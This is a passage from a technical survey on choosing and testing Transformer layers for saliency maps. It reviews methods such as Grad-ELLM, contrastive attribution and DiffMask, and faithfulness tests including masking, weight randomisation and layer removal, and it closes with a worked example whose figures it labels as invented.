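Most users want scores for the words of the prompt, so they still need to pick a layer or combine several. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose a method called Grad-ELLM that looks only at what the last position takes from each token. For layer $k$, let $o^{(k)}$ be the attention output at the last position, $v_i^{(k)}$ the value vector of token $i$, and $\ell$ the logit of the next token. The score is

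$$H_i^{(k)}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_c^{(k)}}\;\lambda_i^{(k)}\,v_{i,c}^{(k)}\Big)$$

If $\lambda_i$ is the attention weight, this is gradient × activation for the attention output, divided among the tokens that supplied it. Huang and Chan instead rescale the match scores between query and keys so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which spreads the map over more tokens. For example, match scores of 2, 1 and −1 would give attention weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, but rescaled scores of 1, 0.67 and 0.

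Grad-ELLM adds up the maps of 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers. Huang and Chan chose the number that performed best for each model and dataset, and found that using every layer was not always best. They suggest that using too few layers leaves out useful evidence and using too many adds noise. The scores still belong to positions, so at a deep layer a token's score reflects whatever its position has collected from earlier words.

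The test they designed may be more useful than the method. It builds on an existing test that sets token embeddings to zero at random, with each token's score as its probability of staying. A good map should keep the next-token probabilities nearly unchanged, a property called sufficiency. The reverse version removes tokens with the same probabilities, and a good map should then change the output a lot, which is called comprehensiveness. The trouble is that maps with higher scores keep more tokens. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the original test gave these results:

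| | Random scores | Integrated Gradients | Grad-ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of tokens kept | 80 | 18 | 62 |
| Sufficiency (higher is better) | 0.132 | 0.089 | 0.138 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

Random scores beat Integrated Gradients on sufficiency simply because they left more of the review in place. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a map's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed share $\pi$:

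$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. Raising them to the power $\alpha=0.5$ gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53 and stay in the same order. After this rescaling, every method keeps the same expected number of tokens. The final result is the area under the curve as $\pi$ goes from 0.05 to 0.95. But a score of exactly zero stays zero at any positive power, so a map that gives zero to half the tokens can't keep more than half of them.

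On this test, Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness over five datasets on both main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It beat DeepLIFT, an older gradient method, by 0.919 to 0.887 on one model and by 0.520 to 0.517 on the other. The second gap is only 0.003, and the first comes from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, on which even random scores reached 1.888. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.550, slightly below the 0.567 for plain attention in the last layer. No method was clearly best on sufficiency.

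Huang and Chan also tested Grad-ELLM on a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B. It did slightly better than last-layer attention on comprehensiveness (0.420 against 0.416) and worse on sufficiency (0.593 against 0.619). They chose the number of layers using the same measure they report, so gains this small are weak evidence that combining layers helps.

Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need a lot of context to make any sensible prediction or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. In the older deletion and insertion tests, rescaling the match scores worsened Grad-ELLM's results on Llama and hardly changed them on Mistral. Grad-ELLM's clearest advantage is speed, with one map taking 0.32 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 6.45 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

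### Tracing a wrong answer through the layers

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, by Tan, Zhang and colleagues, looks for both the words behind a mistake and the layers where it arose, by explaining why a model scored a wrong token above a right one. The output it explains is the difference between their logits:

$$\Delta\ell=\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\ell_{\text{right}}$$

A word that raises both logits by 3 doesn't change the difference between them, so it doesn't appear in the map. Words with positive scores push the model toward the wrong token, and those with negative scores push it toward the right one.

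The scores come from AttnLRP, which gives one for every hidden state. Tan and colleagues then add the links between layers. To find what the hidden state at position $j$ of layer $t$ received from position $i$ of an earlier layer $s$, they store its gradient $g_t^{(j)}$ and compute

$$A_{j,i}=\sum_k h_{s,k}^{(i)}\;\frac{\partial\,\big\langle h_t^{(j)},\,g_t^{(j)}\big\rangle}{\partial h_{s,k}^{(i)}}$$

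These links show which positions supplied the change at each position, whereas comparing two neighbouring layer maps shows only the net change. Running a separate backward pass for every position would be slow, so the method processes several copies of the text at once. For 252 tokens on Qwen3-0.6B, using 16 copies cut the time from 1.26 to 0.09 seconds.

In one case, Qwen3-0.6B had to repeat a request word for word and then suggest two names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it wrote "First" instead of an opening bracket. The input map gave strong scores to "First" and to the bracket in the prompt, so it was hard to see why the model chose the wrong token. In the layer graph, support for the two grew at a similar rate until layer 16, where support for the bracket, drawing on tokens such as "brackets such as", jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and briefly exceeded support for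 "First". The position of "First" then made large contributions to the last position at layers 18, 20 and 23, and the position of the bracket did so at layers 22 and 24. "First" finished ahead by 5.25.

This account is more specific than any merged map could be, but it is still only a description. The study's masking test removes words from the input, so it supports only the input maps. Blocking the contribution at layer 18 would show whether that step decided the outcome.

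Tan and colleagues found a plausible explanation in the input map alone for most failures in following instructions, writing code and acting as an agent. Usually the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. The layer graphs explained some of the remaining cases, but many failures in mathematics stayed unexplained. For example, the graphs didn't show why Qwen3-0.6B, after writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, continued with the digit 0 instead of 1. Each graph node sums about a thousand relevance values for a hidden state into one number, which probably hides the arithmetic.

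The selection of cases also favours the method, because Tan and colleagues kept only failures in which replacing one token put the model back on the right track. These made up 17 to 41 per cent of failures, depending on the benchmark. Errors that build up over several steps would rarely be included. Deciding whether a map "explains" a failure also requires judgement. On the coding tasks, two annotators at first agreed in only 47.4 per cent of cases, and in 88.2 per cent after discussing the categories.

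Tan and colleagues then looked for patterns across failures. In Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, the last position's relevance rose from an average of 0.66 at the embeddings to 18.85 at the final layer. They read this as the model gradually favoring the wrong token more strongly. But the output is read from the last position, which must therefore hold the whole difference at the end, so its relevance would also rise if the other positions only passed theirs to it.

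For the 23 failures that the input maps hadn't explained, they divided the last position's relevance at each layer into three sources: the first token of the text, all other tokens, and a remainder they call self bias. The remainder was largest in the early layers. Other tokens contributed most in the middle layers, and the first token's share grew towards the final layers. The middle-layer peak fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the last position collects information from the prompt well after the first layers. The remainder is harder to interpret because it is whatever the graph's links don't account for, and the graph leaves out weak links.

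The largest changes in these sources usually came between layers 20 and 26, and Tan and colleagues recommend focusing on the last six to eight layers to correct such failures. However, the last position's relevance is about 29 times as large at the final layer as at the embeddings, so the largest absolute changes would tend to come late anyway. The layer profiles also did not separate the failures into types, since groups based on how relevance grew with depth were unrelated to groups based on where the relevance came from.

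The same analysis was applied to Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one mathematics example, the first token's average contribution fell from 0.145 in the smallest model to 0.041 in the largest, and the other tokens switched from supporting the wrong digit to supporting the right one.

### Scores for heads and neurons

One could also score what each layer adds instead of its hidden states. Jantsch and colleagues' Layer-wise Target Propagation does this for individual attention heads and feed-forward neurons, but it doesn't rank layers. It works backwards from the correct token, crediting each component for its direct effect on the logit and for its effect through later layers.

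The scores agree fairly well with activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its value from another run and measures the change. Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B both ways, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right person's name. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

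Keeping only the new method's top-ranked components also restored the correct prediction better than keeping those chosen by most other rankings. On factual statements, the new method's combined score for removing and restoring components was 123.5, compared with 92.8 for ranking heads by activation size. On the sentences with names, ranking by activation size did slightly better, 92.9 against 86.9. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, the new method was well ahead on both tasks.

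Adding up the scores of all heads and neurons in a layer would not rank the layers reliably. If a head in layer 5 supplies information that a head in layer 9 passes on, both get credit for it. The method also loses about 2.3 per cent of the score at each layer as it works back from the output. If those losses compound, less than half is left after 32 layers, so early layers would rank low partly because much of the score is lost before reaching them.

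## How can a choice of layer be tested?

Layer totals can't be compared, so "layer 7 is the most salient" usually means that layer 7's map did best on a faithfulness test. That result can come from luck or from the way the test removes words. A convincing claim requires a test on texts that weren't used to choose the layer, and some evidence that doesn't come from saliency scores.

### Choosing the winner on the test data

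Suppose 12 layers have equally good maps, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.012. If the errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.63 standard errors, or about 0.02, above its true value. The errors are usually correlated, because researchers test every layer on the same texts. A correlation of 0.75 reduces the overestimate to 0.01, which is still close to the gap between layers 6 and 7 in Hou and Castanon's revealing test.

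Comparing more options inflates the best score further. Four scoring methods at 12 layers give 48 candidates, and the best of 48 independent scores overstates performance by about 2.2 standard errors.

FocusViT avoids this inflation by choosing its layers on validation images. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) also use separate data to choose which layers to remove from a language model. They rank the layers on each task's training set and measure accuracy on its test set. In a later experiment, though, they retrain the shortened models for up to ten rounds and report the round that scores best on the test set. With a quarter of the layers removed, their method then scores 60.5 and an older one 59.6, a margin small enough that choosing the round this way could matter.

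### What masking does to the model

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example of how damaged texts can distort an explanation. Someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. The random starting weights and training settings largely determine that output, so they also influence the explanation.

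Hase and colleagues' solution is to train the model on damaged texts as well. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points.

The new training also changed which explanations looked good. One measure is how much confidence a model loses when it sees only the top-ranked tokens, so lower is better. They used it to compare two explanation methods on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. LIME fits a simple linear model to predictions on masked copies of the input, and Anchors searches for words that almost always fix the prediction. Anchors scored better with ordinary training (11.9, against 20.0 for LIME), but LIME scored better with the new training (27.1, against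 31.0 for Anchors).

Retraining produces a different classifier, so it can't be used to explain one already in use. For such a classifier, Hase and colleagues recommend hiding tokens from attention or replacing them with the mask token, the two methods that disturbed standard models least. Setting embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did.

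Masking can also favour one layer over another, because maps from different layers may select different kinds of token to mask. In Mohebbi and colleagues' probes, for example, SEP often scored highly in the higher layers. Masking SEP may lower a classifier's confidence simply because the classifier was never trained on text without it. It is safer to leave CLS and SEP unmasked for every layer.

Beating a random order is also weak evidence for a choice of layer. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) replaced the trained weights of the classification network on top of BERT with random ones, then removed tokens in order of importance until the prediction changed. On SST-2, every method they tried needed fewer removals than a random order, and the one based on Shapley values needed about half as many, even though these models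 had no learned decision rule to explain. A layer's map should therefore beat both a random order and the map from the same layer under an untrained classification network.

### Disagreement between methods and measures

Different saliency methods often rank the same words differently. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, Integrated Gradients (IG), DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values on 500 texts from each of five datasets. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.43 for an older recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a Transformer. A tau of 0.11 means two methods agree on about 55 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On SST-2, IG and DeepLIFT agreed closely on the recurrent network (0.87)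 and hardly at all on DistilBERT (0.05).

Part of the disagreement probably comes from words that barely matter, since tau counts every pair equally. Neely and colleagues also argue that a ranking captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, so several rankings may be equally faithful. They conclude that agreement doesn't measure quality. This applies to layers too, so how closely a map from layer 9 matches IG at the input or the map at layer 3 doesn't show how good it is.

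Retraining can change a map even when the predictions stay the same. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the classification network. For texts on which both classifiers made the same prediction, they took the top-ranked quarter of tokens from each map and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 56 per cent for IG across 16 combinations of model and dataset. Two random quarters would overlap by about 14 per cent, so the maps are much more similar than chance, but the layer that scores best after one training run may not score best after another.

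*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how much the masking method matters. The team split 1,022 breast MRI samples by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. A vision Transformer processed each scan slice by slice, and a second Transformer combined the slices to predict no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Seven saliency methods then ranked the image patches. For the deletion test, the team removed the highest-ranked patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the image's lowest intensity, or excluding them from attention.

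The table gives the area under the confidence curve for some of the methods, where lower is better.

| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Hidden from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM (gradient-weighted attention) | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
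| HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beats a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does worse than random. With attention hiding, the best methods beat a random order by 0.176. The black and white values were outside the range of intensities in the test images, so these values themselves probably caused much of the fall in confidence.

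Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods changes with the masking. This is hard to confirm for the top two, Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout, because they differ by at most 0.010 and their 95 per cent intervals overlap in every column. Their order also depended on the measure, with gradient-weighted rollout doing slightly better over the first 30 per cent of removals and Grad-CAM doing better on insertion. The model was only 57 per cent accurate, and it is unclear whether the ranking would be the same for a stronger model.

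In one comparison, merging attention across layers made practically no difference. Attention in the last layer scored 0.407 on deletion and 0.562 on insertion, while rollout over all layers scored 0.413 and 0.565. But averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes worsened its deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475. A researcher who switches between class-specific and general maps while comparing layers could easily mistake this effect for an effect of depth.

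### Maps that people agree with

Comparing maps with human annotations doesn't require damaged inputs, but it measures how plausible a map is to people rather than how faithful it is to the model. Suppose a film-review classifier relies on a rating of "2/10" at the end of the text, while annotators marked "dull plot". Choosing the layer whose map best matches the annotations would favour a map that hides the classifier's reliance on the rating.

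De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, point out that people often want explanations in order to find such faults, where the model doesn't behave like a person. In the MRI study, too, most of the class-specific maps of a malignant case highlighted the lesion, although the methods' deletion scores differed widely. After a faithfulness test, annotations are still useful for checking whether the model relies on the same evidence as people.

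### Randomising weights layer by layer

A saliency map should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing weights with random values, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output down. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients at each ReLU, hardly changed even when the whole network was random.

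The IG and gradient × input maps still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph after several rounds of randomisation, and their absolute scores stayed correlated with the originals. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost at once.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the cumulative test on BERT with SST-2. The words' IG scores stopped resembling the originals as soon as the classification layer was randomized. They explain that IG multiplies the gradient by the input, which carries an image's outline into the map, whereas for text the products are summed over the entries of each embedding and largely cancel. They used only a handful of sentences, with ten random trials per layer.

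Zafar and colleagues' results look quite different. They ranked tokens by plain gradients, and the top quarter for a trained model overlapped by 69 per cent with the top quarter for the same model with a random classification network. Two trained models overlapped about as much. This is probably because they used the gradient's length, which has no sign. Random weights in the classification network can change whether a token counts for or against the class and still leave it among the tokens with the strongest effect.

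The test can be adapted to a single layer's map. For gradient × activation at layer 7, we randomise only layers 8 to 12. The hidden states at layer 7 stay the same, so any change in the map must come from the gradient. If the signed map barely changes even though the output does, the map mostly reflects the hidden states and isn't a good explanation of the decision.

However, a map that changes more when layers are randomised isn't necessarily a better map. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that a map of pure noise scores near-perfectly on the test under the usual similarity measure, because two noise maps have nothing in common. They also randomised one late layer of an image classifier with residual connections and found that the output changed little. A faithful map should therefore change little too. Transformers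 also have residual connections, so this warning very likely applies to them. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as a pass or fail. Sarpong and Commey likewise call it necessary but not sufficient.

### Learned masks at every layer

De Cao and colleagues ask a different question, which is how early a model has enough information to ignore a word. Their method, DiffMask, works as follows:

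1. A small classifier at each layer $k$ reads the hidden states up to that layer and votes to keep token $i$ ($v_i^{(k)}=1$) or drop it ($v_i^{(k)}=0$).
2. At depth $l$, the token survives only if every vote so far was to keep it, so $z_i=\prod_{k=0}^{l}v_i^{(k)}$.
3. A learned neutral vector replaces the dropped tokens, and the model runs again on the masked text.
4. Training pushes the small classifiers to drop as many tokens as possible while the output stays close to the original.

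This design avoids a problem with searching for the fewest words that preserve a prediction. Suppose a model has to decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search finds that a single 8 gives the same answer, although the model had to count all the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues call this problem hindsight bias. DiffMask's small classifiers receive only what the model has computed by a given layer, and they have to work across a whole dataset. In this toy task, they kept every digit at the embeddings and only the 8s and 1s one layer later.

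A 24-layer BERT was given a passage and asked where a football team had practised. DiffMask dropped the name of the hotel where the team had stayed only after 13 to 16 layers. On a sentiment task, DiffMask masked 46.3 per cent of the input tokens to a 12-layer BERT without lowering the model's F1 score.

A second version of DiffMask masks hidden states instead of words. The sentiment model could work without CLS and SEP as inputs, but their hidden states were the most important. This evidence comes from changing the model's computation instead of taking gradients, and it supports the view that these positions collect information from the rest of the text. DiffMask still depends on what small classifiers can learn to detect, and it doesn't identify which layer has the best saliency map.

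### Removing layers

Measuring accuracy after deleting each layer in turn is slow, so many researchers use a shortcut that compares the hidden states before and after a layer:

$$\text{score}_l=1-\frac{h^{l-1}\cdot h^{l}}{\lvert h^{l-1}\rvert\,\lvert h^{l}\rvert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. A layer that barely changes the direction of its input scores near zero, so researchers treat it as unimportant.

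Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a layer can have an arbitrarily low score even if removing it takes accuracy from perfect to zero. Suppose a layer changes the hidden state from (1, 0) to (1, 0.01), which gives a score of 0.00005. If each of the next three layers multiplies the second entry by ten, that entry reaches 10 and can determine the output, whereas it would have stayed at zero without the small change.

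They then removed each of 28 middle layers from three language models and measured accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between the score and the change in accuracy had a strength of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Layer 16 of OLMo had a very low score, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66 per cent. The score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 per cent of cases, compared with 96.4 per cent for a random ranking. Even a useful score would rarely give the exact rank among 28 layers, but more than half of the cases were large errors.

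The importance of a layer also depended on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41 per cent on a mathematics dataset and 1 per cent on a programming one. Removing one layer could raise or lower the importance of another, so a ranking made by removing layers one at a time may not hold when several are removed together.

### Why removal and saliency can disagree

The layer that matters most when removed need not have the best saliency map. Suppose layer 8 passes its input on unchanged, so removing it has no effect. Its output is identical to layer 7's, so the saliency maps at the two layers are identical too. If layer 7 has the best map, layer 8 ties with it despite contributing nothing to the model.

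Conversely, removing a layer could ruin the classifier even if the layer's map is a poor guide to which words mattered. For example, the layer might add a vector that the later layers need, but its map could still be a poor guide because the vector is the same for every hidden state.

Removing a layer is also a large change, whereas a gradient measures the effect of a small one. If two layers supply the same evidence and a later layer needs only one of them, removing one may have little effect even though both contribute. Removal also gives later layers hidden states that did not occur in training, just as masking words gives a model unfamiliar inputs.

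### A fair test of a 12-layer classifier

Suppose we want to test whether gradient × activation ranks the words of a film review better at a hidden layer than at the embeddings. Because the classifier uses only CLS at the last layer, the candidates are the embeddings and layers 1 to 11.

The measure should be fixed before the test. This test uses the average drop in the predicted class's probability after hiding the top-ranked fifth of the words from attention, with CLS and SEP left in place. Every layer is scored with the same method, including any correction for normalisation. Otherwise, a difference between layers could come from the method, as in Hou and Castanon's comparison, which changed the decoding along with the layer.

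The researcher trains five copies of the classifier from different random seeds and sets aside 2,000 new reviews, half to choose the layer and half to test it. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Map | Drop on the first half | Drop on the second half | Gain over embeddings on the second half, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.11 ± 0.03 |
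| Embeddings | 0.21 | 0.21 | – |
| Layer 1 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.01 ± 0.03 |
| Layer 2 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.01 ± 0.03 |
| Layer 3 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.03 ± 0.03 |
| Layer 4 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.04 ± 0.03 |
| Layer 5 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.06 ± 0.03 |
| Layer 6 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Layer 7 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Layer 8 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.06 ± 0.03 |
| Layer 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 ± 0.03 |
| Layer 10 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.00 ± 0.03 |
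| Layer 11 | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |

Layer 7 scores highest on the first half of the reviews, but its score falls from 0.31 to 0.28 on new reviews, where layer 6 does just as well. The data support the claim that layer 7 beats the embeddings, but not the claim that it is the best layer. If the difference between two layers varies from review to review with a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes about 3,500 reviews to estimate the average difference to within 0.01.

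The intervals should come from resampling both the reviews and the five training runs, as Hase and colleagues do with their data and models. Otherwise the intervals describe only one classifier.

A layer picked at random from the 11 would score 0.24 on average, so 0.03 of layer 7's gain over the embeddings comes from using a hidden layer at all, and 0.04 comes from choosing layer 7. A map that adds up layers 5 to 8 should be compared with maps that add up other sets of four layers. There are only 330 sets of four, so the researcher can test them all. If a third of them do as well, the choice of layers hardly matters. Huang and Chan's controlled test is useful for this comparison because it keeps the expected number of tokens equal when maps have very different score distributions.

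The researcher then repeats the test with the mask token, with insertion instead of deletion, and on other tasks such as news topics. If layers 7, 6, 7, 5 and 8 score best in the five copies, and layer 9 scores best in the news classifier, "the middle layers" describes the result better than any single number.

The last step is to change the hidden states themselves. At layer 7, the researcher replaces the hidden states at the two highest-scoring word positions with the layer's average hidden state, then does the same at two random positions. If the probability of "negative" falls from 0.92 to 0.55 with the highest-scoring positions replaced, but only to 0.88 with the random ones replaced, the map's highest-scoring positions matter at layer 7. The researcher still needs to mask the words, because the hidden states at those positions also contain information from other words.

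If the researcher replaced every hidden state at a layer, including the one at CLS, with those from a positive review of the same length, the classifier would give exactly the positive review's output. The result would be the same at layers 2, 7 and 11, so replacing every hidden state can't rank the layers.
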